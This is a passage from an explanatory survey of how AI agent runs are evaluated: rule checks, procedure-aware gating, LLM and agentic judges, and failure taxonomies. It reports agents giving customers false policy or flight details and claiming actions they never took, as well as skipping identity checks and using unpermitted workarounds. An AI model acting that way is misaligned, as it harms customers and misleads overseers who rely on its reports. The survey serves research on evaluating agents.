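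*AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) expresses such rules in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events. Its example G(search → F cite) means that at every point in the run (G), a search must eventually (F) be followed by a citation. The order rule for refunds could be written ¬refund W eligible, where W stands for "weak until". This rule forbids a refund before an eligibility check succeeds, and a run with no refund also satisfies it. Rules can also apply to values found in the run, such as every order the agent touched.

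Elkoussy and Perez also use a grounding rule to find answers that an agent gave from memory. The rule requires every file path, identifier and number in the final answer to appear in some tool output. If two agents give the same correct answer about a codebase, but one searched the files and the other opened none, the second agent's answer fails.

Each rule has a weight, and the compliance score is the weighted share of rules that the run satisfied:

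C = 1 − (weight of broken rules) / (weight of all rules)

If the five refund rules have equal weights, the run that skipped the check and paid $102 scores 0.8, and the one that skipped it and paid $120 scores 0.6. The logic doesn't supply these weights, and Elkoussy and Perez acknowledge that the choice of weights strongly affects the score.

A coded check on the order of an agent's actions can already find many faults in runs that benchmarks pass. *PolicyGuide* (2026) counts "near misses" in τ²-bench, which are record changes an agent made in a passing run without first doing a lookup the policy requires. For agents with no added safeguards, 25.4% of the changes in airline and 47.6% in retail lacked at least one required lookup. The figure for telecom was zero, but *PolicyGuide* warns that its check has little power there, so this is not evidence that agents followed procedure better in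 telecom.

Other rules depend on what people wrote. Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026) estimate in *PolicyGuard* that about two-thirds of the requirements in τ²-bench's airline policy concern procedure: obtaining consent, making lookups first, summarising the change for the customer, and following a set order. Code that reads the whole trajectory can check the lookups and the order. Consent is harder to check because a script that searches for "yes" will miss "go ahead" and accept "yes, but not on that card".

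Kang and colleagues built a verifier that uses a language model instead of keywords. Before each change, the model reads the conversation and the policy, then allows or blocks the change. To test how much the conversation mattered, they removed it and kept the policy and the record of tool calls. None of the 104 runs of tasks that required a change succeeded, because the verifier could not distinguish legitimate changes from forbidden ones. With the conversation restored, 26% succeeded.

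### Procedure-Aware Evaluation

Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, check both action rules and truthfulness with one method, Procedure-Aware Evaluation. They divide an agent's actions into reads (retrieving information), writes (changing records) and communications (messages to the user). The method then uses four checks to compare these actions with the policy, the tools' outputs and each other.

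| Check | What it compares | A refund run that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Policy compliance | Actions with the policy | The agent pays without checking eligibility |
| Policy faithfulness | Statements about the policy with its text | The agent says the fee is 10% |
| Execution consistency | Claims about actions with the actual calls | The agent says it has paid but never called the payment tool |
| Data faithfulness | Stated facts with the observations | The agent says the order cost $130 |

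A check scores 1 if the run never fails it and 0 if the run fails it even once. Two further checks concern the user. Intent adherence asks whether the agent respected the user's stated preferences and understood the information they gave. Question fulfilment asks whether it answered every direct question or explained why it could not. A run counts as a success only if it completes the task and passes all six:

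U′ = U × I_pc × I_pf × I_ec × I_df × I_intent × I_qf

U is the benchmark's own score for the task, either 0 or 1. The other terms are policy compliance, policy faithfulness, execution consistency, data faithfulness, intent adherence and question fulfilment. A corrupt success is a run with U = 1 and U′ = 0. Advani points out that a run can't be both a corrupt success and a false success, because a false success has failed the task.

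Cao and colleagues applied the formula to runs by GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 on τ-bench's retail and airline tasks, with four runs per task. GPT-5 was also the judge, and it received the policy, the task's expected results and the full transcript. In the table below, "gated" means that a run also had to pass the six checks, and pass^4 is the chance that all four runs of a task succeed.

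| Domain | Agent | Success | Gated success | Corrupt share of successes | Pass^4 | Gated pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | GPT-5 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 27% | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| Retail | Kimi | 0.61 | 0.27 | 56% | 0.31 | 0.04 |
| Retail | Mistral | 0.68 | 0.16 | 76% | 0.46 | 0.03 |
| Airline | GPT-5 | 0.60 | 0.44 | 27% | 0.44 | 0.18 |
| Airline | Kimi | 0.48 | 0.30 | 38% | 0.28 | 0.06 |
| Airline | Mistral | 0.40 | 0.09 | 78% | 0.18 | 0.02 |

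Between 27% and 78% of the successes were corrupt. In retail, Mistral beat Kimi on ordinary success (0.68 to 0.61) but fell behind once the six checks were applied (0.16 to 0.27). The checks also lowered GPT-5's pass^4 in retail from 0.58 to 0.24, and no agent scored above 0.24 in either domain with the checks applied.

False statements to customers about the policy or the data made up 35% of the errors in GPT-5's corrupt successes on airline tasks, 65% in Kimi's and 55% in Mistral's. In one Kimi run, the agent moved a customer to the correct flights, and the database matched the expected one exactly. But the agent had told the customer that the second flight left at 5 p.m., when the tool had returned 23:00. In a Mistral run, the customer agreed to pay $69, but the agent charged $209.

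### How reliable the corrupt-success figures are

GPT-5 judged all three agents' runs, including its own, and GPT-5 scored highest. A model may grade its own work too generously, so the size of GPT-5's lead is uncertain. This bias is less of a concern for the reversal between Kimi and Mistral, because neither was the judge.

Cao and colleagues checked the judge's verdicts in three ways. First, they compared flags for unnecessary calls and for harmful or disallowed actions with the list of actions each task expected, and counted a flag as confirmed if the action was not on the list. This confirmed 60 of 67 flags for unnecessary calls and 155 of 171 for harmful or disallowed actions. Second, they reviewed a random sample of 150 flags of other types by hand and confirmed 134 (89%). Third, they read all 131 corrupt successes in the airline domain and confirmed 30 of 32 for GPT-5, 34 of 36 for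 Kimi and 60 of 63 for Mistral.

The comparison with expected actions is the weakest of these because it has the same flaw as a reference trajectory. It would confirm a flag on a harmless action if the task's author had not listed that action. The full reading is much better evidence. In it, the judge's precision was about 95% overall, with almost no difference between agents. Excluding the two unconfirmed cases lowers the corrupt share of GPT-5's airline successes only from 27% to 25%.

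False alarms also explain little of the drop in pass^4. GPT-5 had about 90 sound successes on the airline tasks, and the judge wrongly flagged 2 of them, or roughly 2%. If such mistakes were independent, they would affect about 9% of the tasks with four sound successes. Pass^4 actually fell by more than half, from 0.44 to 0.18.

But all three checks began with runs that the judge had flagged, so they don't measure how many violations it missed. If GPT-5 overlooked its own errors more often than those of other models, its precision as a judge would be just as high. The true rates of corrupt success could therefore be higher, and GPT-5's lead smaller, than in the table. Checking this would require reviewers to read a random sample of the runs the judge didn't flag.

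Some of the violations were not the agent's fault. The simulated customer sometimes sent the marker that ends the conversation in the same message as the final "yes". The agent then had no turn left to act, so the judge recorded the agent's promise as broken. Four of Mistral's 14 execution-consistency errors in the airline domain involved this marker.

The checks also rely on the policy having one correct reading. In *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, Cao later examined the policies and found 17 points where the text was ambiguous or silent, 15 of them in the airline policy. One clause lets an agent offer a certificate for a delayed flight "after confirming the facts and changing or cancelling the reservation". In one run, GPT-5 took this to mean that a change had to come first, so it changed the flights and issued a $150 certificate, the amount the benchmark expected. The run failed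 because the benchmark's author had read the clause differently and expected no flight change. GPT-5 succeeded in 32% of runs on the airline tasks with such ambiguities and 64.5% of runs on the other airline tasks.

A judge of policy compliance also has to choose how to interpret the policy. This affects the retail verdicts less, because the retail tools enforce more of the rules. For example, the tools reject a second modification to an order, so it makes no difference how the agent interprets the policy's "once per order".

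### Rules drawn from the agent's instructions

Writing rules by hand takes time, and a long policy can contain dozens. In *Willful Disobedience*, Sharma, Barke and Zorn (2026) automate this with a tool called AgentPex. A language model extracts the explicit rules from the agent's standing instructions and tool descriptions. For τ²-bench's airline agent, it found 68 rules about output and 36 about the order of actions. It also extracts forbidden sequences of tool calls and limits on arguments, and it predicts a plan and a final state from the task. Judges then score the run from 0 to 100 on each set of rules.

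The overall score is a weighted average with a cap:

S = min(lowest critical score, weighted average of all scores)

The cap prevents good results on minor points from hiding a serious failure. The rules about output and the predicted plan always count as critical.

In one run, a customer with seven flight reservations asked the agent to find and cancel any duplicates. The agent cancelled the right two, and τ²-bench gave it full marks, but AgentPex gave it 85. The agent had made subjective remarks, such as telling the customer that the new itinerary "now makes more sense". Four times it had written to the customer and called a tool in the same message, which its instructions forbid. It also hadn't looked up the reservations again after cancelling them. This last fault was found by comparing the run with a plan that AgentPex had predicted, so that check has the same weakness as any reference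 trajectory, except that a model wrote the reference instead of a person.

Sharma and colleagues tested AgentPex on 424 τ²-bench runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini. GPT-5 mini extracted the rules and judged the runs. Of the 58 Claude runs with perfect benchmark scores, 48 (83%) contained at least one violation. However, 449 of the 723 violations across all Claude runs involved combining text and a tool call in one message. This violation occurred in 128 of Claude's 140 runs, so it probably accounts for most of the 83%. GPT-4.1 broke the same rule 29 times, and o4-mini never did.

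AgentPex is a weak predictor of task failure. Its score for the output rules separated failed from successful runs with an AUROC of only 0.68. With a cut-off of 65 points, it flagged 48% of the failed runs. AgentPex measures whether the agent followed the procedure, so this isn't a defect, but it can't replace a final-state check. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge this, noting that errors in the database often don't show in the conversation.

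There is little evidence that AgentPex's verdicts are right. People reviewed 13 flagged violations from the telecom domain and found no false alarms. They also traced 10 extracted rules back to the instructions. Nine were accurate, but the other had lost a condition and so would apply to runs it was never meant to cover. Evaluating a run costs about two cents and takes about 139 seconds, so an operator could afford to have several models judge the same run and see where they disagree.

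### Whether every broken rule does harm

AgentPex's overall score combines minor and serious violations, so it can favor a model that commits serious ones. The model with the highest average, o4-mini at 62.9, was the only one of the three that changed customers' accounts without the required identity check, which it did seven times. An operator choosing by overall score would therefore have picked the model most likely to give a stranger access to an account. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came last with 57.6, partly because it repeatedly committed the lesser violation of writing to customers while calling tools.

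The gate in Procedure-Aware Evaluation has a similar problem, because one failed check disqualifies a run no matter how serious the fault is. A wrong departure time and an unnecessary transfer to a human agent both turn a success into a corrupt success. Cao and colleagues list this as a limitation and suggest weighting violations by risk. Without that weighting, the 27% to 78% they report is how often agents broke a rule or misinformed someone. The share of runs that would have hurt a customer or the company is probably smaller.

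Violations that did no damage are still worth recording because they help an operator predict how the agent will behave in later runs, even if they reveal little about the current one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes did sums in its reply instead of using the required calculator. In the example that Sharma and colleagues give, $248 + $259 = $507, it got the right answer, but the rule exists for the times when it would get the sum wrong.

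Sharma and colleagues argue that instructions should state which rules are mandatory and which are advisory. For the refund, the shop could make the identity check, the eligibility check and the amount mandatory, so that breaking any of these rules fails the run. Breaking a rule about tone or message layout could lower a weighted score instead. This would also reduce the number of alerts. People who receive a warning for every stylistic slip soon stop reading the warnings.

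Harm can be hard to establish even when the violation is clear. In one GPT-5 run, a customer falsely claimed to be a Gold member. The agent looked up her account, which listed her as a regular member, but still described her as Gold in its note to a human colleague. Cao et al. warn that the colleague would have compensated an ineligible customer. But *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* notes that she was flying business class, which meets the policy's eligibility clause regardless of membership status. A data-faithfulness check should fail the note because it was false, but the error may not have cost the airline anything.

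In other cases, it is disputed whether the agent broke a rule. *Soteria* (2026), which presents a system that enforces rules while an agent runs, describes a τ²-bench task in which a customer wanted to cancel two reservations. An agent built on GPT-5.4-mini upgraded one of them to business class, which made it eligible for cancellation, and then cancelled both. It also never checked whether the customer had already flown, a check that *Soteria* requires. The benchmark gave the agent full credit. *Soteria* treats the upgrade as a workaround that the policy does not permit. However, *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* found that the benchmark's expected actions for this task include changing a basic-economy reservation, and that the policy leaves unclear whether a flight upgraded to business counts as a business flight. The paper recommends that developers look for such gaps in a policy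 before anyone writes the expected actions.

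## Language models and agents as judges of a run

Some questions about a run have no exact test in code. A script can confirm that an eligibility check came before a refund, but not that the agent explained the restocking fee fairly. Evaluators often give such questions to a judge, a language model that reads the run and returns a verdict.

### How to build a judge

You, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge*, write an ordinary judge as a function:

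ŷ = J(x, C)

Here x is the run, C is everything else the judge receives, such as the policy or a list of criteria, and ŷ is the verdict. An ordinary judge can't add to x or C, so its builder decides in advance what evidence it can use.

How much of a run the judge sees matters most when a fault doesn't change the part it reads. *trajectory-judge* (2026) planted faults in correct runs and gave one judge only the final reply. When the fault left the reply unchanged, that judge flagged the faulty run no more often than the correct original.

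The question put to the judge can be as short as "Did the agent achieve the goal?", but then the judge has to work out what the goal required. A rubric lists the requirements as separate questions. A reference answer, such as the expected $102, narrows the judgement further, though it can lead the judge to reject a valid result that the answer's author didn't foresee. *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (Lù and Reddy, 2026) uses hints that are looser than a reference answer. For a task that involves replying to a forum post, the hint is that the comment has to appear on the post's page.

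A judge can score the whole run, each requirement or each step. Step scores show where a run went wrong, but they take more work to produce and check. The verdict needs a fixed format that a program can read, usually a label and reasons for each question. *Online Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) includes "insufficient evidence" among the possible outcomes, so its judge doesn't have to guess.

A rubric for the refund might look like this:

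| Question | Evidence the judge must cite |
|---|---|
| 1. Did the customer receive exactly the order total minus the fee? | Order record, policy text, payment record |
| 2. Did a successful eligibility check come before the refund? | The step numbers of both calls |
| 3. Is every statement in the reply about the amount, fee and payment true? | The observation behind each statement |
| 4. Did the agent read or change any record without authority? | The call and the rule it broke |
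| 5. Did every step add information or advance the refund? | Any step that did neither |

The judge answers "yes", "no" or "can't tell" to each question and treats the agent's own statements as claims to check. A few lines of code then pass the run if the first three answers are "yes" and the fourth is "no", or send it to a person if any of these four is "can't tell". The fifth answer goes into the report but doesn't affect whether the run passes. Because code combines the answers, the judge can't excuse a skipped eligibility check on the grounds that the customer got the right amount.

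The run that skipped the check and paid $102 should fail only the second question. The run with the payment on hold should fail the first and third, if the payment tool reported the hold. If the tool returned an ordinary confirmation instead, the trace doesn't show the problem, and the judge will probably pass the run and give a plausible reason.

### AgentRewardBench

*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) measured how often judges agree with experts. It collected 1,302 runs by four agents that operate websites, on 351 tasks from five benchmarks, and kept 1,106 for testing. The tasks range from shopping and forum posts to record-keeping in business software. Six experts labelled the runs. A second expert also labelled a subset, and the two agreed on whether the agent had succeeded 89.3% of the time.

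The judge that Lù and colleagues designed receives the goal, the agent's actions and stated reasoning, and the last page the agent saw. The page comes either as a screenshot or as an accessibility tree, a text outline of its elements. The judge's prompt asks four questions:

1. **Success.** Did the actions achieve the goal?
2. **Side effects.** Did the agent perform unnecessary actions that could have unintended side effects?
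3. **Optimality.** Did the agent perform only necessary actions? (Four grades, from complete failure to completely optimal.)
4. **Looping.** Did the agent loop through actions that made no progress?

The experts did not answer the question about optimality, so the benchmark provides no evidence on how well judges answer it.

In *AgentRewardBench*, precision is the share of the runs a judge called successful that the experts also called successful. The most precise of the 12 judges, GPT-4o with the accessibility tree, had a precision of 69.8% and recognised 83.1% of the successful runs. The experts judged about three in ten of the runs it called successful to be failures. Lù and colleagues treat precision as the main measure because developers use judges to choose runs for training, and an agent trained on failures learns to repeat them.

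A more detailed view of the run did not reliably make judges more precise. NNetNav, an older design that judges a run from a model's summaries of how the page changed at each step, had a precision of 52.5%. A GPT-4o mini judge had a precision of 64.5% with the final screenshot, 62.1% with the screenshot and the accessibility tree, and 60.7% with neither. Seeing the final page added less than four points, which suggests that this judge relied mostly on the agent's actions and the agent's account of them.

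Relying on the agent's account caused some of the judges' errors. In one run, the user wanted the product in the second row and second column, but the agent opened the second product in the first row. Its reasoning described this as the right product, and the judge agreed. In another, the agent failed several times to apply a search filter and then wrote that it had succeeded, and the judge accepted the claim. Judges also missed parts of the request. One passed an agent that had only put a box of cereal in the cart when the user had asked it to buy the cereal.

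GPT-4o detected looping well. It caught 96.9% of the runs that experts said looped, and 80.4% of its looping flags were right. Its side-effect flags were almost useless. It caught 91.7% of the runs with side effects, but only 7.7% of its flags were right. The published rates imply that 72 of the 1,106 test runs had side effects, so about 6.5% of flags would have been right if runs had been flagged at random. They also imply that GPT-4o must have flagged more than three-quarters of all runs.

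Lù and colleagues also compared the benchmarks' own rule-based scripts with the expert labels. The scripts had a precision of 83.8%, higher than any judge's, but identified only 55.9% of the successful runs. For example, one task asked for the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. The script accepted only the exact answer "Acadia National Park", so it rejected a full sentence that named the park.

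Such errors changed the ranking of the agents. The table shows each agent's success rate according to the experts, the GPT-4o judge and the scripts.

| Agent | Experts | GPT-4o judge | Scripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 33.0% | 38.0% | 20.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.3% | 35.3% | 16.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 22.3% | 31.7% | 19.5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 17.0% | 17.5% | 13.3% |

The scripts placed Qwen2.5-VL above GPT-4o, although the experts put it nine points below. The judge kept the experts' order but was most generous to Qwen2.5-VL, so the gap shrank to less than four points. (Llama 3.3 can't read images and skipped the visual tasks, so its row isn't strictly comparable.)

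How well a script works depends on what it checks. On WorkArena, the scripts had a precision of 100% and recognised 91.9% of the successes. Dong and colleagues detected no wrong verdicts in their WorkArena sample, which fits this result. Fields in business records leave less room for harmless variation than the wording of an answer.

Lù and Reddy later used the four questions to select training data. They moved the question about success to the end, so that the judge considers possible faults before deciding whether the run succeeded, and shuffled the answer options because judges can favor an option for its position. Gemini 3 Pro wrote 3,000 tasks with hints, attempted them and judged the attempts. Training a small model on the 2,322 runs judged successful raised its success rate on WebArena, one of the five benchmarks in *AgentRewardBench*, from 31.0% to 41.5%. WebArena scores agents with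 scripts, so the improvement was measured without the judge. It shows that the selected runs were useful for training, but not how many the judge had passed by mistake.

Newer models make better judges. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) reran AgentRewardBench in November and found a precision of 81.8% for GPT-5.6 with reasoning, close to that of the scripts in the original study. Its AUROC was about 0.92, and a Claude Opus model reached about 0.93. Both are far above the 0.64 that Advani found for the best judge of customer-service runs, but both the models and the tasks differ. AgentRewardBench includes many failures that are plain from the trajectory, such as an agent repeating itself, whereas Advani's judges had to recognise failures that ended with a confident claim of success.

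*To Jev or Not to Jev* is mainly about decision models, which return a score quickly instead of reasoning at length. One of them, Jev 1.14, had a precision of 87.5% at its default threshold but recognised only 53.3% of the successful runs, much like the scripts. Another, Kev-4B, recognised just 29.3% once its threshold was high enough to match GPT-5.6's precision. A developer choosing training data might accept missing so many successful runs, since they would only have to collect more, but an operator estimating an agent's success rate could not.

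### Judges that inspect the environment

An agentic judge can call tools and look for evidence before it gives a verdict. You and colleagues describe the process as a loop:

a_t ~ π(· | s_t),  o_t = Ω(a_t),  s_{t+1} = u(s_t, a_t, o_t),  ŷ = g(s_T)

At time t, the judge has some body of evidence s_t, which starts as the run itself. Its strategy π selects a check a_t, the check returns a result o_t, and the judge adds that result to its evidence. After T checks, it gives its verdict ŷ. In the refund run with a misleading confirmation, the judge could look up the payment, find that it was on hold, and fail the run. (You and colleagues also count judges that review one another's findings without using an environment.)

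In *Agent-as-a-Judge*, Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues (2024) introduced the use of agents to judge other agents and tested it on software development. Their benchmark, DevAI, has 55 small AI development tasks with 365 requirements in total. In one task, the agent must follow a blog post to write a script that hides text in images, save the images at a given resolution, and produce some that hide the word "FUTURE". Each requirement depends on the one before it, so a reviewer can see how far the agent got.

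Three coding agents, all using GPT-4o, attempted the tasks. Three people then judged every requirement separately, and pairs disagreed on roughly 10% to 30% of the requirements. The three discussed their disagreements until they reached a consensus, which Zhuge and colleagues used as the correct answer.

The agentic judge maps the project's files, locates the ones a requirement refers to, reads them, retrieves relevant parts of the trajectory, and decides whether the project meets the requirement. Zhuge and colleagues added these abilities one at a time while judging the agent OpenHands. Agreement with the consensus rose from 65% when the judge could only answer the question to 76% with the map, 82% with file reading and 90% once it could locate the right files. Retrieval from the trajectory made no difference for OpenHands. Zhuge and colleagues also tried giving the judge a memory of its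 earlier verdicts but dropped it because one wrong verdict led to others.

| Evaluator | MetaGPT | GPT-Pilot | OpenHands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text judge, without the trajectory | 84% | 65% | 60% |
| Text judge, with the trajectory | 69% | 72% | 71% |
| Agentic judge, without the trajectory | 89% | 84% | 90% |
| Agentic judge, with the trajectory | 92% | 87% | 90% |
| Individual reviewers, average | 89% | 85% | 86% |
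| Majority of the three reviewers | 95% | 94% | 94% |

The agentic judge agreed with the consensus about as often as a single reviewer did. The comparison favors the reviewers, if anything, because they wrote the consensus. The text judge agreed 84% of the time for MetaGPT, but a judge that rejected everything would have agreed 78% of the time, because MetaGPT met only 22% of the requirements. For OpenHands, the text judge without the trajectory agreed 60% of the time, compared with 57% for rejecting everything.

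The reviewers spent 86.5 hours, which Zhuge and colleagues price at $1,297.50, at $15 an hour. The agentic judge took about two hours and cost $30.58. The text judge took 11 minutes but cost almost as much, $29.63, because it could not select the relevant material and so read more. These projects had only hundreds of lines of code, and the cost of inspecting a large system could be very different.

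### AJ-Bench

DevAI covers only one kind of work. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AJ-Bench*, tested agentic judges on 155 tasks and 516 runs in three domains:

- **Search** (61 tasks). The agent answers a research question with sources, and the judge can open web pages to check them.
- **Data systems** (42 tasks). The agent reorganises files or changes a Postgres database, and the judge can inspect either.
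- **Graphical user interfaces, or GUI** (52 tasks). The agent edits presentations, documents and spreadsheets on a virtual desktop, and the judge can open the results.

People checked the labels in the data systems and GUI domains and wrote most of the labels in the search domain. The labels for a small part of the search domain came from a majority vote of six models, so a judge could lose points there for disagreeing with other models.

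The judge in data systems and GUI needs the environment as the agent left it. Shi and colleagues rebuild it by replaying the run:

1. They extract the agent's actions from the recorded trajectory.
2. They start a separate copy of the environment in its original condition.
3. They execute the actions in order until the copy reaches the recorded final state.
4. They give the judge the task, the trajectory and tools for inspecting the copy.

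Replay works only if the same actions always lead to the same state. Shi and colleagues therefore removed GUI tasks with unpredictable pop-ups and kept only those whose final state was the same each time. Search tasks need no replay because the judge uses the live web, but Shi and colleagues excluded questions whose answers change quickly, such as those about prices.

The results are F1 scores, calculated here for recognising successes instead of faults. Tools raised GPT-5 mini from 0.59 to 0.72 and DeepSeek-V3.2 from 0.64 to 0.77, an average gain of 0.13. Shi and colleagues give 0.72 as the average score of an agentic judge, but that is GPT-5 mini's score alone. Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.75 without tools, so using a stronger model can help as much as giving the judge access to the environment.

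F1 also hides what the tools changed. The next table shows DeepSeek-V3.2's results without and with tools. For search, the figures are for individual items in an answer rather than whole runs.

| Part of AJ-Bench | F1 | Failures passed | Successes rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide search | 0.64 → 0.72 | 44% → 41% | 30% → 17% |
| Deep search | 0.63 → 0.82 | 21% → 36% | 49% → 17% |
| Files | 0.60 → 0.73 | 50% → 49% | 30% → 9% |
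| Postgres | 0.66 → 0.73 | 70% → 57% | 11% → 6% |
| Presentations | 0.58 → 0.83 | 11% → 11% | 54% → 21% |
| Documents | 0.70 → 0.79 | 39% → 28% | 25% → 17% |
| Spreadsheets | 0.70 → 0.80 | 33% → 19% | 28% → 21% |

Most of the gain from tools came from accepting more of the successful runs. Without tools, DeepSeek-V3.2 rejected more than half of the successful presentations, probably because it could not view the finished slides. With tools, it still passed about half of the failed file tasks and 57% of the failed database tasks. In deep search, where answering a question takes several linked lookups, it passed more failed runs with tools than without them. An operator who wants to catch faulty runs would therefore gain much less from the tools than the F1 scores suggest.

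Shi and colleagues varied how much the judge reasoned, how many turns it could take and what form its evidence took. More reasoning did not consistently help. GPT-5 mini scored 0.72 at low effort, 0.76 at medium and 0.74 at high, while DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.77 with or without extended reasoning. More turns helped, especially when the limit had been very low, and presentations and documents benefited most. On the GUI tasks, screenshots worked best for documents, while screenshots and accessibility trees together worked best for spreadsheets. For presentations, the tree alone did about as well as both.

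The benefit of tools also depended on the model and the software around it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on search and presentations but fell from 0.70 to 0.63 on file tasks. GLM-4.7 doubled its score on presentations, from 0.40 to 0.80. When Shi and colleagues rebuilt the judge with ReAct, a method that makes the model write out its reasoning before each action, GPT-5 mini scored 0.51 on wide search, below its 0.61 without tools. Many of these subsets are small (the documents subset has only 24 runs), so single results are uncertain.

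Shi and colleagues sorted DeepSeek-V3.2's wrong verdicts into four types: failing to call a necessary tool, calling the wrong tool, misreading a tool's output, and reasoning badly from the right evidence. The model rarely called the wrong tool. On file tasks, about 56% of the errors came from misreading the output and about 37% from bad reasoning. In deep search, bad reasoning was the more common cause, at about 54%.

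In one case of misreading, an agent had to fix a wrong number in one layer of a neural network, but changed an unrelated line instead. The judge read the whole file and analysed the agent's change, but never checked the layer. In another case, an agent had to find a paper and rename its file to `answer.html`, but never did so. The judge found that the file didn't exist and said so in its reasoning, yet the recorded verdict was a pass. The judge may have run out of room before its final verdict, or the software may have extracted the wrong part of its output.

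The main example of bad reasoning is less clear-cut. The task was to move all files with duplicate content to another folder, and the agent left one copy of each in place. The judge compared both readings of the instruction and rated the agent's as defensible, but the benchmark's script required every copy to move. A person might well agree with the judge, so some of the errors in this category may be disagreements about what the task required.

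### Newer models with and without tools

Results from late 2026 are mixed on whether tools improve a judge. A comparison of five agentic judges by You and colleagues found uneven gains on three benchmarks, mostly of human preferences between responses. *AgentHorizon* (Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models as judges of long desktop tasks. People recorded themselves carrying out pairs of similar instructions, such as two requests for a logo that differ in one shape. Swapping the recordings within a pair produces a competent run that doesn't match its instruction. The benchmark has 1,373 items, with a median of 121 steps.

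A direct judge received the trajectory in a single prompt, while an agentic judge could search the screenshots and action logs. The table shows balanced accuracy on the 528 hardest items. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of correct runs accepted and the share of mismatched runs rejected, so a judge that always gives the same verdict scores 50%.

| Model | Direct judge | Agentic judge |
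|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 68.6% | 80.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.4% | 77.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 66.5% | 69.2% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 77.6% | 70.4% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 60.1% | 46.8% |

GPT-5.5 gained 12 points from tools, while the two open-weight models in the table lost 7 and 13. The models used different agent software, which could explain part of the difference. But running GPT-5.5 in the software that Qwen used changed its result by only 3.7 points.

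*AgentHorizon* and *AJ-Bench* test different uses of tools. The agentic judges in *AgentHorizon* had no live environment, so tools could only help them find evidence already in the record. This may be why a direct judge did nearly as well as the best agentic one.

Judges with similar overall scores can also tend toward opposite errors. As an agentic judge, GPT-5.5 accepted 72% of the correct runs and rejected 90% of the mismatched ones. Qwen 3.6 27B, as a direct judge, accepted 94% of the correct runs and rejected 62% of the mismatched ones. GPT-5.5 would be safer for catching mismatched runs, but it would also send many more correct ones to human reviewers.

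Unwanted side effects were the type of failure the main judges identified least often. In one mismatched run, the work was complete, but a status update went to a company's all-staff channel, which the instruction had not asked for. Claude Opus 4.7 passed the run, while GPT-5.5 rejected it. However, *AgentHorizon* covers only near misses by competent people and provides little evidence about how these judges handle crashes or loops.

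### When each kind of judge fits

A text judge suits questions that can be answered from the trace, such as whether the reply matches the observations or whether the customer agreed to a charge. It needs no access to the environment, and a simple version is often good enough. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) compared a simple judge with WebJudge, which extracts the key points of a task and scores every screenshot before it decides. On 931 phone runs, with both judges using GPT-5 mini, the simple judge was right 90.8% of the time and WebJudge 87.6%, though WebJudge used 20 times as many tokens.

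But a text judge can use only the record. It may accept a claim that nothing in the record contradicts, and a confident closing message makes this more likely. It may also reject good work that it can't inspect, as DeepSeek-V3.2 did with the presentations.

An agentic judge is more useful when the decisive evidence is outside the trace, for example in a finished document or a cited web page. It needs an environment it can read or someone can rebuild. Rebuilding is safe only in a sandbox, because replaying the refund run against the shop's real payment system would refund the customer twice. On a live system, the judge has to read the current records, which may have changed since the run. If the agent said at noon that a payment had cleared when it was still on hold, and the payment cleared by evening, a judge checking that evening would find nothing wrong with the reply.

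The judge can also alter the state it is supposed to check. A judge with write access might overwrite a file or repair the fault it has just found, and even opening an email can mark it as read. The inspection tools in *Online Agent-as-a-Judge* are read-only for this reason. *SkillTV-Bench* (2026) gives its agentic judges the trajectory and the finished files inside a container, separate from the original system. *WeaveBench* (2026) starts its judge in a new process for every case, so that no files or conversation carry over from the previous case.

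Tool calls also add cost, so *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) recommends compact judgements for frequent decisions. It also describes a compromise system, VAGEN, which reads the trajectory and probes the environment only at selected points. The refund shop could more simply use a script to check after every run whether the payment went through, the fact most likely to be missing from its traces, and add the result to the text judge's input. The shop would then need an agentic judge only for cases where nobody can predict which evidence will matter.

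## Reviewing trajectories and locating the decisive error

The author of the refund rubric already knew which faults to ask about. With a new agent nobody knows that yet, so developers start by reading runs. A typical review has five stages:

1. **Sample some runs.** The reviewers pick runs at random and include some that passed every check, because they would otherwise never see a corrupt success.
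2. **Note the first thing that went wrong.** For each run, a reviewer writes a short note in free text, such as "paid before checking eligibility". Later faults often follow from the first, so the note can stop there.
3. **Group the notes into failure types.** "Paid before checking eligibility" and "cancelled before asking for consent" might both become "acted before a required step". Each type gets a written definition and examples.
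4. **Measure agreement.** Two or more reviewers apply the definitions to the same runs without consulting each other. If they often disagree, they rewrite the definitions and try again.
5. **Search for each type.** A script or a judge goes through all the runs, and people check a sample of the results.

Reviewers write notes first because those who start from a ready-made list of types will mostly find what is on the list. Measuring agreement before the search also matters, because a judge will apply a vague definition to thousands of runs without flagging the vagueness.

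### MAST, a taxonomy built from traces

In 2025, Cemri and colleagues used this approach to build MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy. A multi-agent system divides a task among several agents, so that one might write code and another test it. Six experts studied 200 traces from seven open-source systems. The traces averaged more than 15,000 lines of text each. The experts used grounded theory, a method from sociology in which researchers derive categories from the material instead of choosing them in advance.

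MAST has 14 failure types in three categories:

- **System design.** For example, an agent disobeys the task specification, repeats a step or loses the conversation history.
- **Misalignment between agents.** For example, an agent ignores another agent's input or fails to ask for clarification.
- **Task verification.** For example, the system stops too early or doesn't check its result properly.

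Three of the experts labelled the same 15 traces independently and reached a kappa of 0.88. That is high agreement, but 15 traces can include only a few cases of the rarer types, so it is little evidence of how reliably people recognise those types. For larger numbers of traces, MAST uses a language model as the judge, as *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (2026) notes in its overview of the field.

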